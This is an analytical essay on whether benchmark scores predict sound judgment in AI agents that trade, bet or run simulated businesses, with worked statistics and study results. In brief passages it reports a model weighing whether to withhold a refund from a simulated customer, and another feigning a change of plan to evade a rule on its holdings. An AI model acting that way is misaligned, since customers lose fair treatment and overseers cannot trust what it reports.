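# Does benchmark strength predict sound judgment when AI agents manage money and resources?

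## Benchmarks, money and what counts as sound judgment

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools over many steps. For example, it places an order or sends an email, reads the response, and acts again. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) describes the simplest agent as a loop in which the model keeps calling tools, with each call building on the ones before. The software around the model, called its harness, supplies the tools, the standing instructions and any memory the model has of earlier steps.

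Some of these agents now manage money. In a talk titled *Vending-Bench*, Petersson (2026) describes how Andon Labs, the company behind the benchmark of the same name, has put agents in charge of a shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm. Anyone choosing a model for such a job can look up its test results in minutes, but its record with money is much harder to find. The question is whether the test results can substitute for that record.

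### What a benchmark score records

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks whose answers can be checked by a program or against an answer key. A typical item is a mathematics problem or a software bug with tests for the repair. *KellyBench* (Grady, Parker and colleagues, 2026) cites an item from a popular coding benchmark that requires the agent to implement a sampling algorithm from a 1992 paper. The score is usually the average over all the items, and a mistake on one item doesn't affect the next.

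Benchmark strength means a model's standing on general tests of reasoning, knowledge or coding, such as a rank or an index score. One such index is the Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 tests and reports index scores for 264 models. The method comes from educational testing, where examiners must compare students who sat different papers. Each model has a capability C, each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope a, and the three combine as follows:

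expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives an example of two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4. A model with a capability of 150 should score 59% on the one with the shallow slope (0.08) and 72% on the one with the steep slope (0.21). Epoch AI sets the scale by placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

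When a model has several scores on one benchmark, for instance from different reasoning settings, Epoch AI keeps the highest. This is sensible for an index of peak capability, but the owner of a trading account has at least as much reason to care about the model's worst performance.

### What money adds

An exam question has a right answer before the model sees it, but a decision to buy a share at today's price does not, and tomorrow's price shows only one possible outcome. *LiveTradeBench* (Yu, Li and You, 2025) contrasts trading with web and computer tasks, where each action produces a predictable change. In trading, the market moves independently of the agent, whose orders change only its own holdings, and feedback is delayed and noisy.

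The patterns that predictions rely on can also change over time. Grady and colleagues contrast chess, where a knight always moves the same way, with European football, where home advantage weakened when the pandemic kept crowds away, which biased older prediction models.

In *CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026), an agent runs a fictional software company for 500 simulated days, starting with $1 million. Spending on research reduces the company's cash immediately but may take weeks to affect revenue or reputation. Because of this delay, an agent can make a poor decision and see no sign of it in the accounts for some time.

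An account that falls by 50% needs a gain of 100% to recover, while an average over test items has no such asymmetry. Some losses also leave no chance to recover. In CEO-BENCH, for example, the simulation stops if cash falls below zero. Forecasting skill alone therefore does not protect an agent. Grady and colleagues note that a bettor whose predictions beat the public's on average can still go broke by misjudging its advantage on a few bets. The bettor also needs calibration, so that its stated probabilities match how often the events happen, and a rule for deciding how much to stake.

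### Prudence and profit

An agent shows sound judgment, or prudence, when its decisions suit the evidence, the stakes and the possible losses at the time, whatever the outcome. The idea is old in decision analysis. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, quote Ward Edwards, who called every real decision a bet and wrote that its evaluation "must depend on the stakes and the odds, not on the outcome".

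Suppose two agents each have $10,000 and face the same five bets. Each bet pays even money and wins 55% of the time. The careful agent stakes a tenth of its balance every time, which for these bets is the Kelly stake, the share of wealth that maximises long-run growth. The reckless agent stakes its whole balance every time. There is about a 5% chance that all five bets win, in which case the reckless agent finishes with $320,000 and the careful agent with $16,105. Otherwise the reckless agent finishes with nothing. The careful agent finishes with about $5,905 even if it loses all five bets.

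A run, which some papers call a seed, is one complete attempt at a task, and repeated runs of the same model differ by chance. In 100 independent runs of the reckless agent, about five would end at $320,000 and the rest at zero. A leaderboard ordered by final balance would put those five at the top. Averaging over runs would still rank the reckless agent first, because the few large balances raise its expected balance to $16,105, compared with $10,510 for the careful agent. The median balance is zero for the reckless agent and $10,781 for the careful agent.

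People readily accept the distinction but have trouble applying it. Baron and Hershey gave 20 students descriptions of decisions, with the odds stated, and asked them to rate the thinking from −3 (inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician chose a heart operation that kills 8% of patients. The students rated that choice 0.85 on average when the patient lived and −0.05 when the patient died. Across all the matched cases, success raised the rating by 0.70 points. The sample was tiny, but *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023), a pre-registered replication with 692 participants, also reports the effect.

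Outcomes carry some information. Baron and Hershey acknowledge that a bad result is fair evidence of a bad decision when the judge cannot see what the decision maker knew, and that people can learn something about the odds from the results of a series of similar decisions. A single profitable quarter is weak evidence about either the quality of a decision or the odds.

Trust law also distinguishes sound judgment from good results. Under the New Hampshire General Court's *Reviewing Compliance*, a trustee's prudence depends on how the trustee acted given the facts at the time, and a return below a financial index is not evidence of a breach. The Utah Legislature's *Standard of care* (2025) requires "reasonable care, skill, and caution" and a reasonable effort to verify relevant facts. It also requires each investment to be judged as part of the whole portfolio, so a holding that looks rash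 alone may be prudent alongside the others.

Liu, Lai and colleagues (2026) scored this kind of judgment by audit in *AStockArena*. They gave 13 models simulated accounts to trade ten Chinese shares at live prices, then compared each agent's report with its orders, account records and the news available at the time. A typical audit gap was justifying a purchase by revenue growth while ignoring large losses in the same document. Claude Opus 4.5 earned the highest return, 10.84%, but had at least one gap at 68.3% of the trading points that the auditors checked. GPT-5.2 had the lowest rate among the models that traded, 52.2%.

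Gaps include checks that the records could not settle, but these matter little. Most gaps arose on the evidence checks, where confirmed faults alone affected 63.36% of points. The audit's reliance on written reports is a more serious concern, because an agent may weigh a fact without mentioning it.

Grady and colleagues instead asked people with experience at quantitative betting funds to write a 52-point rubric for scoring an agent's strategy. About 55% of runs that scored 0 to 5 went bankrupt, compared with about 8% of runs that scored 11 to 18. Part of that link is built into the rubric, which awards points for sensible staking.

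Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, needs neither a key of correct choices nor a record of outcomes. Helzner measures how closely an agent's choices follow expected utility, the value of each possible result weighted by the agent's own probability for it. If option i has expected utility Uᵢ, then

chance of choosing option i = e^(kUᵢ) / (sum of e^(kUⱼ) over all options j)

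At k = 0 the agent picks at random, and as k grows it almost always picks the option that is best by its own estimates. This measures consistency, which is only part of prudence, so an agent with absurd probability estimates could score very well.

### Backtests, live markets and simulated businesses

A backtest replays past data as if the outcomes were still unknown. In KellyBench, for example, agents bet through the 2023–24 English Premier League season at real bookmakers' odds. Researchers can repeat a backtest as often as they like, and every model faces the same season. The weakness is look-ahead leakage, in which knowledge of later events reaches the agent through its training or its data. In one run, GPT-5.4 wrote that it knew Burnley had lost 0–3 to Manchester City, but still followed its statistical model. The only safeguard against using the score was an instruction to follow a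 rule-based strategy, backed by the threat of a ban.

A live-market test runs in real time, so no training data can contain the answers. LiveTradeBench tested 21 models for 50 trading days in 2025, on US shares and on Polymarket, a site where people bet on future events. But 50 days is a small sample, and a live market can't be rerun. GPT-4.1 had the best return in shares, 6.25%, but lost 33.69% on Polymarket over the same period. When the whole market rises, almost anyone holding shares makes money, so researchers need further analysis to isolate alpha, the part of a return that the market and other common factors do not explain.

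Some benchmarks have the agent run a simulated business. The original Vending-Bench gives it $500 and a vending machine that costs $2 a day. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the successor, which lasts a simulated year, adds hostile suppliers and failed deliveries, and averages the final balance over five runs. Because the business is simulated, researchers can restart it and see how much the results vary. In the original test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest average net worth, $2,217.93, but its worst run ended at $476, less than the $500 it started with.

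The customers are simulated, however, and a model may notice. Petersson describes a run in which Claude Fable considered withholding a refund for a defective item because a simulated customer could not be harmed. We can't tell from such a run how the model would treat a real customer.

### Reading an account

The usual measures are easiest to see on a small account. This one opens with $1,000 and goes through five steps.

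| Step | Balance | Return on the step | Highest balance so far | Drawdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | – | $1,000 | 0% |
| 1 | $1,200 | +20% | $1,200 | 0% |
| 2 | $900 | −25% | $1,200 | 25% |
| 3 | $990 | +10% | $1,200 | 17.5% |
| 4 | $792 | −20% | $1,200 | 34% |
| 5 | $1,188 | +50% | $1,200 | 1% |

Return is the change in the balance divided by the opening balance:

return = (V₅ − V₀) / V₀ = (1,188 − 1,000) / 1,000 = 18.8%

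The five separate returns add up to 35%, but the account grew by much less because each loss left less money for the next gain to build on.

Drawdown is the fall from the highest balance so far. With P for that peak and V for the current balance,

drawdown = (P − V) / P

The maximum drawdown here is 34%, at step 4, and the final return alone does not show it.

The Sharpe ratio divides the average return above the risk-free rate by the variability of returns:

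Sharpe ratio = (average return − risk-free rate) / standard deviation of returns

The average return here is 7% a step and the standard deviation is 30.7%, so with a risk-free rate of zero the ratio is about 0.23 per step. Analysts usually scale the ratio to a year, and only ratios on the same time scale are comparable. The ratio treats returns above and below the average alike. In this example, the 50% gain at the end contributes more to the standard deviation than either loss.

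Ruin is the loss of the whole bankroll (V = 0). An agent can't recover from it, because any percentage gain on zero is zero. Small risks of ruin add up over a long run. If each step carries a chance q of ruin, the chance of surviving n steps is (1 − q)ⁿ. With a 1% chance of ruin each day, an agent has about an 8% chance of lasting 250 trading days.

Rank correlation, unlike the other measures, compares whole lists of models. Spearman's version, ρ (rho), runs from −1, where one ranking reverses the other, to 1, where they agree exactly. With n models, no ties, and d for the gap between a model's two ranks,

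ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n(n² − 1))

If four models rank 1, 2, 3, 4 on a benchmark and 2, 1, 4, 3 by profit, the rank correlation ρ is 0.6. Yu and colleagues compared their 21 models' returns with their scores on LMArena, a public ranking based on people's votes between rival answers. They found a ρ of 0.054 for shares and −0.38 for Polymarket. With so few models, chance alone could easily produce either figure.

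### On average, or for one model and one job

"Does benchmark strength predict sound judgment?" can mean whether models with higher benchmark scores manage money and resources better on average. A rank correlation across many models and tasks is the natural way to test that. The question can also mean whether a high score is enough to trust a particular model with a particular task. To decide that, the owner needs to know how likely the model, in the harness it will use, is to lose more than the owner can bear.

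The same model's results can vary widely between runs. In CEO-BENCH, the best run of GPT-5.6 Sol ended with $11.3 million, second among 16 models, but its other two runs went bankrupt around day 190. All three runs used the same random seed for the simulated market, so the gap came largely from the model's own choices. The harness also affects results. When Chen and colleagues moved Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol from a minimal harness into Claude Code and Codex, two popular programming harnesses, both models took far fewer turns per simulated day and earned less.

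A few runs without bankruptcy are weak evidence of a low bankruptcy rate. Qwen 3.7 Max avoided bankruptcy in all three of its runs, but an agent with a 63% chance of going bankrupt in each run would still survive three in a row about 5% of the time.

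## How well general scores predict results with money

LiveTradeBench offers the most direct comparison between general scores and trading results. From 18 August to 24 October 2025, Yu and colleagues gave each of 21 models two simulated accounts that traded at live prices, one with $1,000 for US stocks and one with $500 for Polymarket. On each trading day, the model received recent prices, summaries of the latest news and a record of its earlier allocations, and replied with the percentage of the account to hold in each asset and in cash. The stock account covered 15 large companies, and the Polymarket account covered ten yes-or-no questions, such as whether Russia and Ukraine would reach a ceasefire in 2025. Trades cost nothing, which inflates the returns of agents that trade often.

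All 21 models made money in shares, with returns between 1.78% and 6.25%. On Polymarket only four did, and the results ranged from a gain of 20.54% to a loss of 57.62%. A few of the models illustrate how little the two sets of results had in common:

| Model | Return, shares | Sharpe ratio, shares | Return, Polymarket | Sharpe ratio, Polymarket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 6.25% | 2.64 | −33.69% | −1.74 |
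| o3 | 6.04% | 2.57 | −54.84% | −3.68 |
| GPT-5 | 5.31% | 2.19 | −23.96% | −0.49 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 5.15% | 2.18 | 1.63% | 0.43 |
| Grok 4 | 4.30% | 1.75 | 7.38% | 1.01 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 3.63% | 1.45 | 20.54% | 2.38 |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | 1.78% | 0.60 | −57.62% | −1.81 |

Across all 21 models, the Sharpe ratios in the two markets have a rank correlation of about 0.06.

Yu and colleagues tested whether the agents were merely guessing by recalculating the returns with allocations that were several days old. On Polymarket the delay cost about 2%, so the agents' timing had some value there. In shares, allocations two days old did very slightly better than fresh ones.

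Returns also depend on how much an agent keeps in cash. On 10 October most of the shares fell sharply and every agent lost money. Gemini 2.5 Pro had moved money into cash beforehand and lost the least that day, but its return over the whole test was the second lowest of the 21. In a rising market, a ranking by return partly reflects how little cash each agent holds.

### What 21 models can establish

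Yu and colleagues report that LMArena scores have a correlation of 0.054 with returns in shares and −0.38 on Polymarket, and conclude that high general ability does not imply strong trading. (Their text refers to returns, but the accompanying plots show Sharpe ratios.) They are right that a high score doesn't guarantee strong trading, but 21 models are too few to establish whether the two are unrelated.

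The usual way to put an interval around a correlation is to convert it to a scale on which the sampling error is roughly normal:

z = ½ ln((1 + ρ) / (1 − ρ)), with standard error 1 / √(n − 3)

With ρ = 0.054 and n = 21, the Fisher z-transformation gives a 95% interval for the correlation of −0.39 to 0.47, which is consistent with a benchmark that is moderately useful or moderately misleading. For Polymarket, the correlation is −0.38 and the interval runs from −0.70 to 0.06. If the true correlation there were zero, chance would produce a value at least that far from zero about 9% of the time.

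Even these intervals are probably too narrow, because they are calculated as if the models were independent draws. The 21 models include four from Anthropic and four from OpenAI, and all of them bet on the same few events. A study would need about 85 models to have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.3, and about 29 for a true correlation of 0.5.

Luck in the returns adds a further problem, because it pulls the correlation towards zero:

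observed correlation ≈ true correlation × √(reliability)

Reliability here means the share of the differences in return that would reappear if every model traded again. If reliability were a quarter, a true correlation of 0.6 would show up as 0.3. LiveTradeBench can't be rerun, so nobody can measure its reliability, but it may well be low. In *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, Wang (2026) found that two runs of the same model in a backtest ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average. That is more than half the gap between the best and worst models in the 2026 market.

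LMArena is also an imperfect measure of benchmark strength, because it records votes instead of testing reasoning or coding. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) compares several measures across 20 models. The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of many tests, has a rank correlation of 0.97 with both GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and a separate coding index. Its rank correlation with LMArena is only 0.75.

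That difference matters more than it may appear. If a is the correlation between two scores, and b is the correlation between one of those scores and returns, the correlation between the other score and returns can lie anywhere in the range

ab ± √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

If the 0.75 correlation also held among the models in LiveTradeBench, then with b = 0.054, the correlation between the Intelligence Index and stock returns could be anywhere from −0.62 to 0.70. On Polymarket, it could be anywhere from −0.90 to 0.33.

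### The claim about reasoning models

Yu and colleagues also report that models built for long reasoning gained no advantage and traded more erratically. They say that DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3-235B Thinking and o3 all had volatility above 140 on Polymarket. Their results show this for DeepSeek-R1 (143.25) and Qwen3-235B Thinking (166.92), but o3's volatility was 97.27, close to the 95.27 of GPT-4.1, which is not a reasoning model.

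The pattern reverses in share trading. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B Thinking had the lowest volatility of all 21 models, and o3 had the second-highest return. Extra deliberation may plausibly make an agent overreact in fast-moving prediction markets, but the evidence is weak because it comes from only three models, one of which doesn't fit.

### Why strong fields shrink correlations

A correlation also depends on which models enter the comparison. If they all score within a narrow band, the differences between their scores are small, and everything else that affects profit has more influence on the order. Statisticians call this range restriction. Consider eight invented models:

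| | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| Profit rank | 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 8 | 5 | 7 |

Across all eight models, the rank correlation between benchmark score and earnings is 0.76, and every model in the top half of the benchmark earns more than every model in the bottom half. But among the top four models, A, B, C and D, the correlation is zero. A buyer could use the benchmark to rule out the bottom half, but not to choose among the top four.

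For scores that follow a straight-line relationship with even scatter, the shrinkage has a formula. Let r be the correlation in the full group, and let u be the spread of scores in the narrow group divided by their spread in the full group. Then

correlation in the narrow group = ur / √(1 + r²(u² − 1))

With r = 0.6 and half the spread (u = 0.5), the correlation falls to 0.35.

The models in LiveTradeBench came out over roughly fifteen months, from GPT-4o to GPT-5, and none was very weak, so range restriction probably lowered the correlation for stocks. It cannot explain the correlation of −0.38 on Polymarket, because the formula shrinks a correlation without changing its sign. That result must come either from chance or from a real tendency for models with higher general scores to do worse there.

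A wide field of models has the opposite effect. Epoch AI notes that METR Time Horizons, a test of how long a task a model can complete, covers models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025. Almost any test would rank models that far apart in the same order. A high correlation across such a field is real, but it does little to help someone choose between two models released in the same month.

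### The case for a general factor

There is still good reason to expect benchmark strength to carry over to money, because it carries over to most other things researchers have tested. Epoch AI calculated the rank correlation between each pair of benchmarks in its collection and found a median of 0.73. The median was 0.79 for pairs from the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and only slightly lower, at 0.68, for pairs from different categories, such as mathematics and coding.

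Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* uses principal component analysis to look for the dimensions behind these correlations. The method finds the weighted sums of scores that account for the most variation. The first component accounts for about half the variation and gives positive weight to every benchmark listed for it. The second accounts for much less, and separates out models that do well on agentic tasks but poorly on vision and advanced mathematics. Several Claude models score highest on it, which explains the word "Claudiness" in the title.

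In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) analysed 96 model configurations that had scores on all twelve benchmarks in a leaderboard from the company Artificial Analysis. Four of the benchmarks imitate economic activity, such as professional assignments or customer service. Zhu held out each of these four in turn and predicted its scores from the other eleven benchmarks. A simple average of the eleven explained 77% of the variation in the held-out scores. That is an impressive result for a single number, although the eleven included the other three economic benchmarks.

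None of those tests puts an agent in charge of money, however, and part of the agreement arises because newer models tend to be better at everything. Release date and scale alone explained 46% of the variation. A leaderboard covering many months therefore largely ranks models by age, so Zhu recommends that buyers compare models from the same release window.

Epoch AI contrasts two possible explanations for the general factor: a "deep" one, in which a single underlying ability drives performance everywhere, and a "contingent" one, in which developers train for many separate abilities at once because customers want them all. Benchmark scores look much the same either way. The difference matters for managing money because, under the contingent explanation, a model would become prudent only if its developer worked on prudence. To tell the two apart, Epoch AI suggests testing an unusual skill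 that developers haven't trained for and checking whether scores on it track the general factor.

Forecasting simulated events comes close to such a test. *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026) tests 24 models on events in simulations, so the models can't have read about the outcomes. Forecasting skill had a rank correlation of 0.79 with the Epoch Capabilities Index (95% interval 0.50 to 0.94). A June paper with the same short title, *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026), found a correlation of 0.63 at the forecast horizon where the link was strongest. It also reports a correlation of 0.68 between the index and ForecastBench, which uses real events.

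This is the best evidence that general scores predict at least one part of sound judgment. The November results also weakly suggest that forecasting isn't separate from general ability. Skill in the simulated worlds had a correlation of 0.37 with ForecastBench, which fell to −0.25 when the analysis held the Epoch index constant. Both intervals include zero, so forecasting may still be a separate ability.

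There is less evidence that involves money more directly. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) asked models to predict which ventures would raise the most funds, before anyone knew the answer. It then compared each model's accuracy with its scores on three benchmarks. Only Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert-level reasoning, had a significant positive association with accuracy. A score one standard deviation higher went with an increase of about 0.15 in the correlation between a model's predictions and the funds raised. MMLU-Pro, which tests broad knowledge, and LiveCodeBench, which tests coding, had no such association. The paper presents this analysis as exploratory, and the models predicted fundraising rather than managing money.

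In *Can LLM Agents Price Competitively?* (2026), eleven models acted as merchants bidding to sell to 24 simulated customers. How much thinking effort a model used strongly affected its profit, which favours the view that reasoning helps. Restraint in cutting prices also had a strong effect. Gemini 3.1 Pro won 77.9% of its auctions at an average margin of $1.83, while Claude Opus 4.6 won 67.8% at $2.22. Claude therefore earned more per auction entered, about $1.51 against Gemini's $1.43, despite winning less often.

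### Twenty years in charge of a football club

*FM-Bench* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models over a much longer period. Each of 15 models managed a fictional football club for 20 simulated years. It drafted a squad on the same budget as its rivals, then traded players, negotiated contracts, built facilities and chose line-ups, under a board that could fire it. The simulation paused 340 to 400 times for decisions. At each pause the model started a new conversation, and it could carry plans forward only in a notebook. It could not see players' true abilities, and a rejected bid raised the seller's hidden asking price.

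For a completed run the score is

18 ln(1 + H/60) ± 10 ln(1 + |V|/40) + 6 ln(1 + M/80)

where H stands for points from league finishes, V for the change in the club's net worth after inflation and M for the value of the squad. The middle term is negative if the club lost value. The logarithms limit how far one spectacular success can lift the total, and a club whose manager loses the job for good receives a discounted score.

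Wang and colleagues ran every model three times against scripted opponents. They also ran one "Arena", a league of all 15 models and a script. Eleven of the models also took part in CEO-BENCH, the simulated software company, and the last column below shows the order in which Chen and colleagues ranked them by each model's best run.

| Model | Solo score (mean ± standard deviation) | Tokens per solo run (millions) | Arena place | CEO-BENCH order |
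|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 90.94 ± 5.20 | 31 | 1 | 1 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 88.49 ± 0.15 | 88 | 9 | 9 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 86.66 ± 1.20 | 28 | 10 | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86.40 ± 2.53 | 62 | 6 | 2 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 83.19 ± 12.03 | 75 | 2 | – |
| GLM 5.2 | 83.17 ± 0.92 | 58 | 4 | 8 |
| Grok 4.5 | 81.82 ± 9.87 | 167 | 5 | – |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 80.66 ± 10.38 | 54 | 11 | 4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 79.15 ± 2.67 | 194 | 3 | 10 |
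| Gemini 3 Flash | 79.06 ± 13.45 | 51 | 13 | 11 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75.75 ± 5.03 | 46 | 8 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 75.02 ± 2.46 | 30 | 12 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 74.59 ± 11.02 | 160 | 15 | 5 |
| MiniMax M3 | 68.37 ± 12.33 | 74 | 7 | – |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 36.90 ± 22.73 | 87 | 14 | 7 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that scale, price and vendor do not predict how the models rank. They point out that GPT-5.6 Terra finished above the flagship GPT-5.6 Sol, and the open-weight Kimi K2.6 beat both. But Terra led Sol by only 0.26 points, far less than the variation between runs. Across the 15 models, token use had a rank correlation of −0.19 with the score (95% interval about −0.64 to 0.36).

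The comparison also leaves out benchmark scores. Price and token use are rough substitutes for them, and the top and bottom of the table look much as a general factor would predict. Claude Fable 5, a flagship, came first in both formats, and the small Claude Haiku 4.5 came last in the solo format by more than 30 points. The other 14 models are within 23 points of one another, so a real relationship among them would be hard to see.

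Some habits correlated with the score more strongly than token use did. Higher-scoring models tended to cut spending on youth academies and facilities near the end, when it could no longer pay off (late investment had a correlation of −0.58 with score). They also tended to leave less money idle (−0.50) and renew contracts earlier (0.45). With 15 models, a correlation must reach about 0.52 in either direction to be significant at the usual 5% level, so only the first qualifies. Wang and colleagues also examined six kinds of behaviour, which makes it more likely that one would qualify by chance.

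Claude Opus 4.8 shows that a model can recognize the right decision without acting on it. In year 10 of the Arena, it wrote in its notebook that it should spend its idle cash on better players, and it made a similar note in year 19. Yet it finished with reserves of about 2,100 million. This was a mistake in the game because the scoring rules steeply discount surplus cash. A real business has no known end date, so a large reserve could be prudent there.

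The rankings also changed over time. In one of the three solo worlds, the correlation with the final ranking was 0.19 after five years and 0.78 by year 15. DeepSeek V4 Pro led after both five and ten years but finished twelfth.

### Money tests disagree with one another

If general ability determined results with money, models should rank similarly across the money tests. The solo and Arena rankings in FM-Bench have a correlation of 0.58, even though they use the same game and models. The correlation between the solo ranking and the CEO-BENCH ranking is 0.18 across the 11 models they share. Kimi K2.6 ranks second of the 11 in football (FM-Bench solo) and ninth in software (CEO-BENCH), while Claude Opus 4.8 goes from ninth to third.

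These figures allow a rough estimate of how well a general score could predict results with money. If two money tests have only general ability in common, and each has a correlation of r with it, their correlation with each other should be r². A value of 0.18 implies that r is about 0.42, and the 0.06 between the two markets in LiveTradeBench implies about 0.24. Correlations this modest would be useful for screening a long list but poor for choosing the best one. The estimate is rough because luck within each test lowers the correlation between them, and the interval around 0.18 runs from −0.47 to 0.70.

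The choice of market can matter as much as the choice of model. In *Prediction Arena*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave six leading models $10,000 each in real money to trade for 57 days on Kalshi, a regulated prediction market. Each model lost between 16% and 30.8%. The same models lost an average of 1.1% on Polymarket, where they could search for their own bets but traded only during the second half of the period. How much research a model did was not correlated with its results. Comparing these results with benchmark scores would reveal little, because with six models even a rank correlation of 0.8 is not statistically significant.

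Results also depend on the harness. *When Agents Trade* (2025) tested several trading harnesses live. One of them, TradeAgent, lost 38.72% on Tesla shares with GPT-4.1 but gained 21.91% with the smaller Gemini 2.0 Flash. With another harness, DeepFundAgent, and another company's shares, GPT-4.1 earned 3.79% while Claude Sonnet 4 lost 6.89%. No model did best across all the assets.

General scores do seem to predict how similarly models trade. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) put seven models through 64 market scenarios and removed the part of each model's trading explained by the gap between price and fair value. The remaining trading was more similar between models with high scores, on both LMArena and MMLU-Pro. The 21 pairs in the analysis come from only seven models, so the evidence is weaker than the number of pairs suggests.

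Agents with similar habits can lose money together. In a simulated market, Ross and colleagues used comments to tell every agent that the fair-value signal was 25% to 30% too high and to trade on a lower figure. Every order had pushed the price towards its true value when the comments were neutral, but with the misleading comments the proportion of orders that did so fell to 68% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 54% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 42% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the larger Claude model. Some of this drop may reflect obedience rather than poor judgment, but an account holder would still lose money.

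## Trading tests: skill, luck and remembered prices

A trading agent can profit without making good decisions. The market may rise while the agent holds shares, a few reckless bets may pay off, or, in a backtest, the model may remember from its training how prices moved. The return alone doesn't show which of these happened.

### Market exposure and alpha

Suppose an agent puts half its money in an index fund and half in short-term government bills that pay 4% a year. If the market rises 12%, the agent earns 8%. If the market falls 20%, the agent loses only 8% and looks shrewd, even though it had the same holdings in both cases and never judged any company.

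In its simplest version, alpha, the part of a return that such exposure doesn't explain, is

alpha = (agent's return − bill rate) − β × (market return − bill rate)

where β (beta) measures how strongly the agent's returns move with the market's. Here β is 0.5 and alpha is zero in both years. For the good year, (8 − 4) − 0.5 × (12 − 4) = 0.

Analysts often also subtract other factors, such as the returns of fast-growing companies or of shares that have recently done well, because an agent can favour a whole class of shares without knowing anything about the companies in it.

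How much to hold in shares is still a decision, and it may be the most important one for the account's owner. But one market period can't show whether the agent decided well, because keeping half the portfolio in shares will seem too cautious if the market rises and sensible if it falls.

### Alpha Arena

In October 2025 the start-up Nof1 gave six leading models $10,000 each in real money and let them trade cryptocurrencies for 17 days without human intervention. Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* describes the contest, called Alpha Arena. Every two or three minutes, each model received prices, trading volumes, technical indicators and its account status, but no news and no record of its earlier decisions. It could bet on a price rising (go long) or falling (go short), and it could use leverage, which means taking a position larger than the account.

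With leverage, a few small price moves can decide the result of a short contest. Claude Sonnet 4.5, with an account worth $10,259, bought about $67,000 of bitcoin. Less than 16 hours later bitcoin had risen 2.8%, and an automatic order closed the position at a profit of about $1,840, or 18% of the account. If bitcoin had fallen 1.5%, the stop-loss (an order to sell at a preset price) would have closed the position at a loss of about $1,030.

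Four of the six models lost money. The profits, losses and two of the trade counts come from Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto*. Qwen's trade count comes from Sina's Chinese review of the contests, *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026).

| Model | Profit or loss on $10,000 | Trades |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | +$2,232 | 43 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | +$489 | – |
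| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −$3,081 | 38 |
| Grok 4 | −$4,531 | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −$5,671 | 238 |
| GPT-5 | −$6,267 | – |

Together the six lost 28% of their capital. On 27 October, a week before the end, the two winners, Qwen and DeepSeek, had both at least doubled their money. By the finish, Qwen had fallen at least 39% from its peak and DeepSeek at least 48%.

In *Zero alpha*, Magnus Ross (2025) compared the models with a simulated trader that bought and sold the same six coins at random, with similar leverage and trading frequency. The random trader matched the best model's mid-contest peak profit in about 10% of simulations. By the end of the contest, none of the models had done better than random trading.

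The 10% figure, if anything, overstates the evidence of skill, because it applies to one random trader and the best model was picked from six. If six random traders each had a 10% chance of such a profit, and their results were independent, at least one would reach it 47% of the time. The comparison doesn't prove that the models lacked skill, because a modest edge would be undetectable over 17 days at high leverage.

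Differences in style were easier to see than differences in skill. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rarely went short, while Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so often. Qwen took the largest positions, often several times the size of GPT-5's, so it paid more in fees on its 43 trades ($1,654) than Gemini paid on 238 ($1,331). Nof1 found these habits consistent across several trial runs, even though the models' rankings changed. An agent makes thousands of decisions in a contest but has only one final balance, so a short test can measure its style much better than its skill.

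Some of that behavior was worrying but would not show up in a model's returns. Early versions of the prompt listed prices from newest to oldest, and several models read them in the opposite order even though the prompt explicitly noted the order. When Nof1 temporarily barred a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, from holding its position more than three times in a row, the model recorded a superficial change of plan and went back to holding.

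### The stock contests

Nof1 moved on to US technology stocks in late November 2025, using tokens that track share prices. Eight models each received $10,000 in each of four parallel contests, $320,000 in all. The first was a baseline, the second required strict stop-losses, the third let models see their rivals' results, and the fourth allowed high leverage.

After two weeks the accounts had lost about a third of their capital, and only 6 of the 32 results were profitable, according to a Bloomberg story carried by ThinkAdvisor. Grok 4.20 had the best result, a gain of 34.59% in the contest where it could see its rivals. It gained 12.11% over all four contests. It placed 158 trades in its best contest, while Qwen placed 1,418 under the same prompt.

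Qwen had been one of the least active traders in the cryptocurrency season, but its restraint did not last. The market, the prompt and perhaps the model version had changed, and any of these could explain the reversal. Nof1 reports that small changes in prompt wording altered the models' behaviour.

Winners are easy to find in contests like these. The blog Flat Circle tracked 11 trading arenas and found at least one profitable model in every one, but the median model was profitable in only two. In the stock contests, 19% of models made money. If each of eight models had that chance of making money and their results were independent, at least one would make money 81% of the time.

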